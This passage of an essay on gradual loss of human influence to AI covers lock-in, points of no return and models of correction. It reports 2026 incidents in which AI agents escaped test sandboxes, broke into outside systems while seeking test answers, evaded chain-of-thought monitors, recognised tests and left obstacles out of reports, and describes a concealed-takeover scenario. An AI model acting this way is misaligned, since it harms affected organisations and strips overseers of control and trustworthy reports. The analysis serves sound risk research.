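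The agricultural revolution is a better test of dependency. Farming arguably made life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder physical labour and a poorer diet, although researchers dispute part of the evidence. Farming communities grew and displaced foragers. After some generations they had too many people to feed by foraging, and had probably lost many of the skills. Nobody reversed the change. But many people today live longer and healthier lives than foragers or early farmers did, thanks to medicine and better farming. People can remain dependent on a technology and still escape most of the harm it did, provided they are free to improve it.

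Clarke considers the British colonisation of New Zealand a fairly close analogy to Part I. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and by 1872 they had great influence over the country's future.

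Competition between tribes and the early benefits of trade help explain why the Māori didn't stop the British while they could. The loss lasted because the British had their own aims and the means to impose them, so the analogy fits AI best if AI systems also act on their own aims. The loss was partly reversible. Since 1975 the Waitangi Tribunal has investigated Māori claims, and governments have apologised, returned some land and paid compensation worth a small part of what the Māori lost. The Māori could appeal to a sense of justice that many of the settlers' descendants shared, but AI systems pursuing crude proxies might not have a sense of justice.

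Clarke calls the precedents "far from decisive evidence" and suggests looking for cases where the mechanisms didn't lead to lock-in. The ozone layer is a good candidate. Manufacturers of the chemicals that damaged it fought regulation and questioned the science, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals down. Substitutes were available or within reach, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. People trying to take work back from AI might not have a substitute for it.

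### Whether permanence requires AI that seeks power

One reader of a 2021 overview of threat models (accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe) argued in a comment that none of the five mechanisms would plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe unless the AI systems seek power. Competition and ambiguity already cause trouble, and the commenter saw no reason why they should get much worse over hundreds of years. Regulatory capture is a problem of companies with bad values, which better alignment wouldn't fix. Dependency explains why society would keep AI, but not why it would keep *misaligned* AI. People can depend on AI indefinitely if they can still find and repair its faults. The remaining mechanism, opposition, is a form of power-seeking.

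The commenter's example was social media, which would be very hard to ban but is much easier to improve. YouTube's recommendation algorithm originally maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback.

This distinction between removing a technology and repairing it is sound, and it weakens the electricity analogy. The YouTube case is less convincing. YouTube owned the algorithm, could change it without anyone else's agreement, and stood to gain if viewers were more satisfied. The case is therefore poor evidence about faults that are profitable for the owner, or that nobody can see because the system also influences the measurements.

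Shah gives more weight to dependency. In his summary of Clarke's post, he wrote that dependency and opposition are why he expects lock-in, and that the other three mechanisms matter less. He and the commenter agree about opposition, so they differ mainly over what dependency adds.

Christiano gave two similar reasons in an interview with Filan (2021) for why people would find it hard to take work back from AI. They might have nobody comparably efficient to give it to, and the AI systems could stop them. He imagined 10 billion humans alongside 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. If the humans discovered that things were going badly, the systems might already have seized the machinery people would need to delegate the work to anyone else.

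Christiano didn't expect much of a struggle by default. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible. He thought that if people did fight back, the result could be violent conflict.

If people only depend on AI systems, undoing that dependency is difficult, but they can try many times. Dependency becomes much more dangerous when the systems also resist, because people then have to win a conflict against the systems that feed them. Shah is right to treat dependency as more than a nuisance, but as the commenter argues, it doesn't explain why a loss would be permanent without some further cause.

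Even without an AI system that wants power, people could use obedient AI to make their own rule permanent. The commenter sets this aside because it isn't an alignment problem, but it still affects whether a loss is recoverable. A loss can also be physical, as when Critch's production web uses up the oxygen. People may also stop wanting to reverse a loss. Christiano told Filan that he was scared of society reaching a bad set of values, because people would then be happy with where they were and nobody outside would tell them to try again.

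The term "power-seeking" is also loose. Another participant in these debates thought that a decline driven by proxies could start without any AI system planning to gain power, because training on human approval already rewards some deception and economic pressure favours systems that do well by it. Their behaviour might look like power-seeking even if no single system had that aim. On this reading, the objection still holds, but its condition is easier to meet than it seems.

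A slow decline is probably a long but partial catastrophe if AI systems don't resist repair, nobody uses AI to entrench their rule, the damage is physically repairable, and people still want to repair it. In Clarke's reconstruction of Part I, the decline becomes existential mainly through opposition to repair, including manipulation that changes what people want.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should plan around the point of no return, the day when those trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before AI takes control of the world.

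He gives three examples:

- Developers have confined a superhuman AI but don't know how to align it, and competitors who can't be persuaded of the danger will soon release their own. The AI systems might then need years to conquer the world.
- Weak, narrow AI systems are spreading through the economy and improving much faster than safety techniques. They earn so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown.
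- AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but it has made politics so tribal that companies and governments can't take AI risk seriously.

On Greaves's definition, most of the expected value of the future could already be gone on any of those days. An observer might still count no deaths, find incomes rising and see people in every important office, so the loss would look partial or might not be noticed at all. The same is true of a slow decline that has years left to run but that people have already lost their last good chance to reverse.

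One critic objected that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do. The critic's example was a falling ball and a net that can stop it only below a certain momentum. A 1 kg ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 kg m/s of momentum every second. A net that can absorb 19.6 kg m/s will stop the ball during the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong will stop it during the first four. Nobody can say when it's too late to stop the ball without knowing the strength of the net. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had meant the point of no return for a particular group with a certain amount of influence.

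A campaign group could pass its point of no return decades before a coalition of large states did, which makes the idea harder to use as a date but more useful for asking what means each actor still has to undo the loss. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may disappear gradually over several years, and that the process may already have begun. The loss might then become permanent over a period, as each possible remedy stopped working, rather than on a single day.

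### Institutions that last for millions of years

Past regimes had weaknesses that gave their opponents further chances. Rulers died, successors wanted different things, officials rebelled and foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work humans can, would let a regime remove most of these weaknesses.

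They argue that an institution could store a detailed description of its goals digitally, with many copies and error correction, so that it never changed. The institution could staff itself with AI systems that don't age, and check them against the originals to find and reverse any drift. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, no outside rival would be strong enough to overthrow it. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

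This requires extreme reliability. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and only a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need to keep its annual risk below about one in 1.4 million. No human institution has come close to that, but Finnveden and his co-authors think AI could, because error correction and copying can reduce some kinds of failure almost without limit.

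They argue that lock-in would be technically feasible, which leaves open how likely it is. Someone would have to be powerful enough to establish the institution, and alignment would have to work well enough for AI systems to pursue its goals faithfully. The argument therefore applies better to a dictatorship or a world government than to a slow drift in which competing companies hand over more and more decisions to AI and nobody is in charge. Competition keeps that drift going and makes it hard for anyone to permanently set the goals of the whole system. A drift could still end in lock-in if one company, state or AI system eventually became dominant.

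The 2022 report filled a gap that other writers had admitted to. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky had called lock-in a weak point in his own case that this century is exceptionally important. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy", and his best support was a set of informal notes by Riedel, which the report expanded. He had also been criticised on this point on the blog Overcoming Bias.

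Later work has questioned what should count as lock-in and whether it is always bad. A more recent definition covers any feature of the world that stays stable, within some margin of error, for a long time. The Great Wall of China is locked in by that definition, but people could demolish it, so a long-lasting arrangement isn't necessarily irreversible. The same work suggests that some lock-ins could help people correct mistakes, such as a guarantee that nobody will ever ban criticism. It also warns that values that look good now may look narrow to later generations. A permanent right to criticise would be safer than most other permanent rules, but it would do little for people whose criticism no longer affected anything.

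### A state that tries to take its administration back

Suppose a state employs 100,000 officials to collect taxes, pay pensions and issue permits. It replaces all of them with AI and stops recruiting. Some years later, the government decides that the AI systems are pursuing the wrong goals and that people should do the work again. No state has automated this much of its administration for long enough to provide data, so the figures here are assumptions:

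- The officials' ages were spread evenly between 25 and 65, and they retire at 65.
- After 5 years, 60% of those still of working age are able and willing to return. After 25 years, only 20% are.
- The workload grows by 5% a year, because AI systems can handle rules that would have been too complicated for people.
- Each trained official can train two recruits a year, and those recruits can train others the following year.

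| | After 5 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials still of working age | 87,500 | 37,500 |
| Able and willing to return | 52,500 | 7,500 |
| Officials needed to do all the work | About 128,000 | About 339,000 |
| Share of the work that returning officials can do at once | 41% | 2% |
| Time needed to train the rest | Less than a year | Between three and four years |

If the AI systems keep working as instructed during the transition, the state can recover in both cases. Waiting an extra twenty years makes the retraining about three years longer and much more expensive. In this case the commenter is right that dependency delays reversal but doesn't prevent it. The government might also be able to give the AI better goals instead of removing it.

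The result changes if the AI systems resist. After 5 years, the returning officials can do about two-fifths of the work, which may be enough to pay pensions and collect the main taxes while the rest waits. They also remember how the administration ran before, and can check the AI's figures against records that people made. After 25 years, the state can do almost nothing by hand for the first year or two. If the AI stops or even slows the payments, millions of people will want the government to give in. Ministers would also rely on the AI systems' reports to learn whether the retraining was working.

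Whether the loss can be undone also depends on how the state used AI. Shah, in his exchange with Clarke, expected AI systems to replace individual people at first and whole institutions later. He thought that by the later stage people would probably be far past the point where they could do anything about the future. A ministry that replaced its clerks one by one can rehire people department by department, but one redesigned around AI may have no jobs that a person could do. Clarke noted that human institutions let people start at the bottom and move up as they gain skill and trust, and that institutions made of AI systems wouldn't need to. New recruits would then have nowhere to start, and the training times in the table would be far too short.

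Calendar time is only a rough guide to how far this has gone. In 2021 Christiano told Filan that AI would probably take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. A state that automated during that period could lose its ability to reverse course much sooner than the table implies, even while most of its former officials were still alive and remembered their jobs.

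The state could delay its point of no return by having people keep doing some of the work. If people had continued to run a tenth of the administration, with normal recruitment, about 17,000 trained officials would be available after 25 years, counting those who returned. That would shorten the retraining by less than a year. More importantly, ministers would have some records that the AI systems hadn't written, which they could use to check the rest.

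## Test whether visible warnings would bring a correction

Ministers who keep some records of their own may notice that an automated administration has gone wrong, but they might still not correct it. The hope that slow declines will end as partial ones depends mostly on whether they would act.

For a warning to bring a correction, four conditions have to hold:

- The signs are visible to somebody outside the process that causes them.
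- People read the signs correctly, as symptoms of a decline.
- Somebody is able to act, which takes authority, means and often the agreement of rivals.
- The action lasts after the alarm has faded.

A warning is wasted if any one of these fails. But a slow decline produces many warnings, and only one needs to lead to a lasting correction before the point of no return. The chance of that depends heavily on whether people get better or worse at responding as the decline goes on.

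### Learning from small failures

People who think a slow takeoff is safer usually argue that developers will meet each danger in a weak form first. A system only slightly more capable than one they know to be safe is unlikely to be suddenly catastrophic, and engineers can reason more easily about a fault that resembles one they have seen. Governments could also see which projects looked dangerous and would have time to control them, whereas in a fast takeoff the result might depend on how careful one small team is.

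Taking small steps is safer only if people learn from them. A hundred steps that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe carry a combined risk of about 63%. If people learned enough from each step to cut the risk of the next by a tenth, the combined risk would be just under 10%. But remedies that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones, as the extra sensors do in Christiano's factory story.

Forecasts of disaster often assume that people will watch the danger grow and carry on as before, a mistake some writers call sleepwalk bias. One commenter in a debate about gradual takeovers put spending on AI safety at $100–200 million and the United States military budget at $800 billion to $1 trillion, so safety spending could grow a thousandfold if governments came to see AI as a military threat. The commenter gave the example of airport security, which Americans took lightly until the attacks of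 11 September 2001, after which the government arguably overreacted. On this view, the most serious threat is a single event that destroys institutions before they can respond.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, saw COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that a visible AI disaster would bring a useful correction. By the time he wrote in 2021, the pandemic had killed about 600,000 Americans, and he saw very little change in American institutions. He expected officials to use an AI disaster to demand larger budgets rather than take the particular action that would help. He understates the response to COVID-19, since governments closed schools and paid for vaccines that arrived within a year. But those measures dealt with harm already under way, and governments have done less to prevent the next pandemic.

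The two examples also differ in pace. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in one day, and the response was vast. COVID-19 killed far more people over many months, and people had time to get used to it. If suddenness provokes a strong response, people will be less motivated to act during a slow decline, even though they have more time.

### Technologies that people gave up

In most cases where people gave up a dangerous technology, the harm was plain to see or the sacrifice was small. The United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT after it had brought several bird species, including the bald eagle, close to extinction. The chemical weapons that countries gave up are of little use against a prepared army. Airships were already losing out to aeroplanes before the Hindenburg burned. South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up all the nuclear weapons on their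 territory, but the major nuclear powers have always kept enough to deter an attack. AI is more like those powers' arsenals than like airships, because whoever gives it up alone loses a large advantage.

Physicists on the American atomic bomb project calculated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and others studied whether particle collisions at CERN could cause a disaster. In each case there was a definite event, the first test or the first collision, and somebody had to decide beforehand whether it was safe. When an AI system takes over slightly more of a ministry's work each year, no single event prompts that decision. Each step looks like the previous one, which did no obvious harm, so the safety review may never happen.

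People may then treat the lack of obvious harm as a reason not to worry. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent suspects that an apparent blunder is a trap, but hardly anyone checks a calculator's arithmetic. If people come to trust AI as they trust calculators, they will miss rare, subtle errors.

Losing influence can even feel like gaining it. Someone who types one sentence and gets back a finished film has done what once took a studio, and has every reason to see this as progress, although the AI made nearly every decision.

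### Harm that weakens the response

A decline can also damage people's ability to respond to it. Some researchers call this a disempowerment spiral, in which a threat weakens the people fighting it, then grows and weakens them further. For example, a criminal gang usually takes over a city by frightening witnesses, bribing officers and gaining a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet, rather than by defeating the police in open battle. Each success makes the next one easier.

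The idea helps to explain why people might fail to stop something that has become very bad. A response needs three capacities, and a slow loss of influence to AI could reduce all of them:

| Capacity | What it is for | How a slow decline could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Noticing the problem and working out what would help | People learn about society from AI systems that are part of the problem |
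| Coordination | Getting enough people to act together | Personalised media leave people with little common ground |
| Implementation | Carrying out the decision | Officials, engineers and soldiers no longer have the skills or the equipment |

The damage is usually broad, so it exposes people to other threats. HIV destroys the immune system, and patients then die of infections that a healthy person would survive. Kasirzadeh similarly describes a modest shock toppling a weakened society.

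It's also hard to tell how far a spiral has gone. An organisation may not discover that it can no longer do something until it tries. A government that had never tried to run its tax system without AI would not know whether it still could.

Those who proposed the idea admit they have no rigorous argument that most existential risks work this way. Their examples are mainly cases that ended badly, so the examples can't show how often harm strengthens the response instead. Most infections provoke an immune response that clears them. HIV is an exception because it attacks the cells that organise that response.

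A slow decline caused by AI looks more like HIV, which attacks the immune system, than like a cold. The work that AI takes over includes analysis, journalism and administration, which societies use to notice and correct their mistakes. Early on, AI could make people better at all three, as Davidson expects truthful AI advisers to do. The decline would start to weaken society's ability to correct it only if the systems came to serve people less well while people still depended on them.

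### A quiet period before a takeover

Yudkowsky has described a slow period that, unlike a disempowerment spiral, would leave almost no visible traces. In his account, an AI system that intends to take over benefits from waiting because it can use the time to raise its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. People would notice nothing unusual until everyone died within seconds, though they might already have been doomed for a week. The wait could have been very long from the AI's point of view.

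He thought there might be one useful warning. An AI system might work out that taking over would serve its goals before it worked out that it should hide this, and he thought this order more likely than not. Developers could then see it plotting. Once it learned to hide, they would no longer see the plotting, and he expected them to wrongly credit their latest safety training.

The full story requires an AI system with a coherent long-term goal, great skill at concealment and weapons that nobody has built. Most slow scenarios contain no such system. But even without one, a run of good test results is much weaker evidence of safety once AI systems can tell when people are testing them. Developers can measure whether this is happening, and some of the measurements from 2026 are not encouraging.

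### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. The investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to a test instead of solving it. The damage was limited, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

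Other cases followed quickly. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations on separate occasions during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents during security evaluations. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

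OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot." In response, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its test environments. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, as PYMNTS's title *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests.

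On 20 September, after that work, an agent got out again during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, people noticed the warning and understood it, but their means of acting on it were still too slow.

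OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models. The Russian-language outlet The Insider, in *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, relayed a report that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was examining its agents' odd behaviour on United States government websites during the summer. In one case, agents had published public data from the financial regulator without being asked. OpenAI said it might need to pause again.

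Politicians read the same events very differently. According to The Insider, President Trump considered the fears exaggerated, planned no limits of his own and said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was ahead of China. On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, which the president called "self-policing". The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, outside auditors and a committee of independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

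### Which corrections lasted

By early December 2026, the main responses stood as follows:

| Response | Duration | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, in training models for release | Two weeks | Another agent got out on 20 September |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| No internet access for OpenAI's most advanced models in training | Since training resumed | OpenAI has not announced an end to it |
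| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Under two months | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| White House accord | Open-ended | The first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |
| Federal investigation and California lawsuit | Under way | No result yet |

The pauses were meant to give people time to fix problems, so even a short one could succeed if the problems were fixed. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired what they found. It also said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. The exercise is good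 evidence that the repairs made after the July breach had left serious gaps, and some evidence that the later repairs were better.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the second part. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that evaluate AI systems, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators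 expected future reviews to be more open.

Outsiders may also have seen only a minority of the incidents. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. The allegation is unproven, and the larger number includes events much less serious than the July breach. However, The Straits Times reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 affected organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

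Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released a replacement less than two months later and published its safety test results in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The card's main findings, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, were that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

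That fault resembles one of the two reasons OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1. The new model was worse on this measure than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but OpenAI released it anyway. It may still have been better than GPT-6.1, since the comparison was only with Astra. The new model was also the first OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on alignment tests mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are getting easier for models to recognise. He grants that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.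 These findings mean that OpenAI had less reliable warnings in November than in September, though they don't mean that the model is plotting anything.

Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. At a meeting on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. As of December, the accord has survived its first two months and has a timetable, but we can't yet say that it has changed how anyone trains a model.

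The courts could impose a firmer correction. California wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is little for a company raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The penalties would matter only if the court counted far more violations, so the injunction is the more serious threat. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is also investigating several AI companies.

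### The October 2026 review of evidence

News reports can establish that an incident happened, but they are a poor guide to how AI systems behave in general. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the team independently scored each study on whether its tests measured the right thing, whether they covered all of it, and whether the results would carry over to the real world, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

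They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the properties:

- agency, the ability to pursue goals and use tools independently
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere
- persuasion
- reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it
- self-preservation
- strategic deception

Evidence on autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, was "speculative" because the two available studies conflicted. The verdict on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible".

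These labels grade the evidence and are not estimates of probability. Uuk and colleagues gave no study the top rating for realism. The studies of self-preservation, for example, put models in artificial crises, and one left harmful action as the only way for a model to keep its goal. A model that chose the harmful action might have been solving the puzzle it was given. A realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might be too risky for any responsible researcher to run, so the evidence may never get much stronger.

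The 2026 incidents fill part of that gap because they happened on real companies' systems. But nobody controlled the conditions, so it is harder to say why the agents behaved as they did. Together, the incidents and the studies are stronger evidence than either alone that AI agents can act outside their instructions in ways that matter.

The review's verdict on situational awareness is probably its most outdated. It depends heavily on how strictly one scores the studies, and Uuk and colleagues found that generous scoring would change it to "weakly plausible". All the systems they considered date from mid-2025 or earlier. OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra are evidence against the verdict, although they can't show whether a model that recognises a test understands its situation or has merely seen similar tests before.

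For slow declines, the review's most important limitation is that it excludes passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because of competition or trust until nobody can effectively oversee them. Uuk and colleagues looked only at systems that resist or evade control, so their verdict of "weakly plausible" neither supports nor weakens the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Uuk and colleagues recommend that developers report incidents after release, but they warn that the worst incidents might be impossible to detect, trace or recover from.

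### A loss with no date and no culprit

The incidents of 2026 were an easy test of the four conditions. Each break-in was a distinct event, and probably no more than a deviation in Apollo Research's terms. In the July breach, the victim went public, investigators could read the logs, and the culprit had the power to stop the kind of test that had led to the breach. A slow loss of influence might have none of these features.

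| Condition | Incidents of 2026 | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| The signs are visible | Yes for the worst cases, though many incidents may have gone unreported | Only if somebody measures influence over many years |
| People read them correctly | Developers largely did, while the president thought the fears exaggerated | Harder, because the change makes many people richer |
| Somebody is able to act | OpenAI could pause its own training | No single company or government controls the process |
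| The action lasts | Some technical repairs have, while the pauses were short | It would have to last for decades, against competition |

Even in 2026, less dramatic behaviour was hard to trace to a culprit. The Insider reports that the research laboratory Transluce found uncontrolled activity by AI agents on the websites of two federal departments and several states, but could not tie all of it to OpenAI with certainty. The agents were using public websites in ways the owners had not intended and sometimes forbade, which was not a break-in in the ordinary sense. This is closer to how a slow decline would look from day to day than the July breach was, and it drew far less attention.

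Success on an easy test like this one would have been weak evidence about a harder one, whereas failure would have been strong evidence for pessimism. The result was mixed. The developers that had caused the incidents disclosed many of them, OpenAI accepted delays that cost it money, and outside reviewers got deeper access than before. This is evidence against the assumption that everyone will ignore the warnings. But the repairs that have lasted concern containment, such as internet access and monitoring. They make it safer to keep using AI agents, and nobody proposed them as a way of using AI less.

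The accord has the same limitation. Its controls are meant to catch models that break into computer systems or help with biological and chemical weapons. An AI system that did exactly what a ministry told it to, and gradually left the ministry's officials with nothing to decide, would pass all of them. Auditors could in principle check how much authority people had kept, but nobody has asked them to.

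To correct a slow loss, companies or governments would have to give up a use of AI that was legal, profitable and working as intended, and stick to that decision while their rivals kept using it. The closest any of them came in 2026 was when OpenAI and Anthropic, as Bloomberg notes, both said it would make sense to pace development. GPT-6.2 Astra came out soon afterwards, a few days before Anthropic was due to go public.

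## Calculate how slowness changes the chance of total loss

A slow decline gives companies and governments more years to agree on such a correction. More time should make total loss less likely, but how much less depends on whether people stay able to act. A small model can illustrate this, using assumed rates because nobody has measured the real ones.

Let *h* be the human share of influence, which starts at 1 and would reach 0 if people lost all of it. Let *t* be the time in years.

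### What early data can reveal

Suppose *h* follows one of two curves. On one, people lose about 5% of their remaining influence every year and end up with almost none. On the other, the decline levels off at 40%.

| | Year 5 | Year 20 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = e^(−0.05t), heading for 0 | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| h = 0.4 + 0.6e^(−0.0833t), levelling off at 40% | 80% | 51% | 40% |

Both curves start by falling five percentage points a year, so after five years they are less than two points apart. No existing measure of human influence is nearly precise enough to detect that gap. By year 20 the gap is about 14 points, which people might notice, but on the worse curve they would already have lost nearly two-thirds of their influence.

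Real data have the same problem. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) fitted four curves to the fall in the average mathematics score on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. A straight line and an exponential curve each explained 82% of the variation, a logistic curve 88%, and their own model of skill loss 92%. In their model, if people lose enough skill, it stays near zero even after they give up the technology, whereas the other three curves predict an eventual recovery. Seven rounds of test results can't settle which curve is right, and the scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as curriculum reforms and the pandemic.

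### A constant chance of correction

Now let *h* fall at rate *r*, so that h = e^(−rt), and let corrections arrive at random at rate *c*. A correction permanently freezes *h* at its current value. If *c* is 0.1, people have slightly less than a 10% chance of correcting the decline in any given year.

Influence takes ln(1/x)/r years to fall to a level *x*. The chance that no correction arrives in that time, and that *h* therefore ends below *x*, is

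x^(c/r)

If *c* equals *r*, the chance that *h* ends below *x* is *x*, so there is a 10% chance that it ends below 0.1 and a 50% chance that it ends below 0.5. Final levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. This continuum is roughly what people seem to have in mind when they expect a slow decline to stop partway. *h* never reaches 0, because with a constant chance of correction, somebody eventually acts. They may act very late, though, and in one case in a hundred people keep less than 1% of their influence.

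The outcome depends only on the ratio of *c* to *r*. If the decline is half as fast and corrections keep arriving at the same rate, the average final level rises from one-half to two-thirds. If corrections also arrive half as often, the average stays at one-half and only the timing changes. Slowness therefore helps only if people don't respond more slowly to a slow decline, and the different responses to September 11 and COVID-19 suggest that they might.

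### A chance that falls with influence

A constant *c* also means that people who have lost 95% of their influence are as able to correct the decline as people who have lost none. That is hard to believe, since losing influence can weaken people's ability to respond. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux points out that removing AI would also be complicated and expensive once many institutions use it to make decisions.

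The simplest way to include this is to set c = 0.1h, so that people who have lost half their influence are half as likely to correct the decline in the next year. Added up over all future years, *c* then comes to 0.1/r, and the chance that people never correct the decline is

e^(−0.1/r)

| Rate of decline | Time to lose half | Stops above half | Stops below half | Never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
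| r = 0.6 | 14 months | 8% | 7% | 85% |
| r = 0.1 | 7 years | 39% | 24% | 37% |
| r = 0.05 | 14 years | 63% | 23% | 14% |

Slowness greatly reduces the chance of total loss here. Halving the speed squares that chance, so it drops from 37% to 14%. At r = 0.01, where people take about 70 years to lose half their influence, the chance is about one in 22,000.

Even so, the decline at r = 0.1 has no typical ending and may stop early, late or never. The yearly chance of correction falls from about 10% at the start to 5% after seven years and 1% after 23 years, so if people haven't acted by then, they probably never will.

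People may also need to see some damage before they act. Setting c = 0.2h(1 − h) makes corrections unlikely at first, when little seems wrong, and again at the end, when people can do little about it. In this version, the chance of total loss at r = 0.1 is still 37%, but waiting for damage makes the partial losses worse. Only 22% of cases now stop with h above one half, and 41% stop below it.

### A chance that falls with the calendar

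People's ability to correct a decline could also shrink for reasons unrelated to how much influence they have lost. Officials who remember the old way of working retire on schedule, and AI systems may get better at resisting repair even while few institutions depend on them. Suppose that c = 0.1e^(−0.1t), which halves about every seven years whatever happens to *h*. Then *c* adds up to exactly 1 over all future years, so the chance of total loss is e^(−1), or 37%, however slow the decline.

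A slower decline adds years, but people almost never correct it in that extra time. Suppose *h* falls by only 1% a year. After 23 years people still have 79% of their influence, but the chance that they will ever correct the decline is below 10%. An observer who judged the danger by how much influence people had lost so far would underestimate it.

A slower decline makes partial losses milder but leaves total loss just as likely. At r = 0.6, 10% of all cases are corrected and stop above half, while 53% are corrected and stop below it. At r = 0.05, 53% stop above half and 10% below.

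*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper, uses the same mathematics to analyze whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time) added up over all future time. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, faster progress is safer, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. In the model of decline, the random event is a correction instead of a catastrophe. A faster decline is therefore more dangerous, because it leaves less time at each level for a correction to happen.

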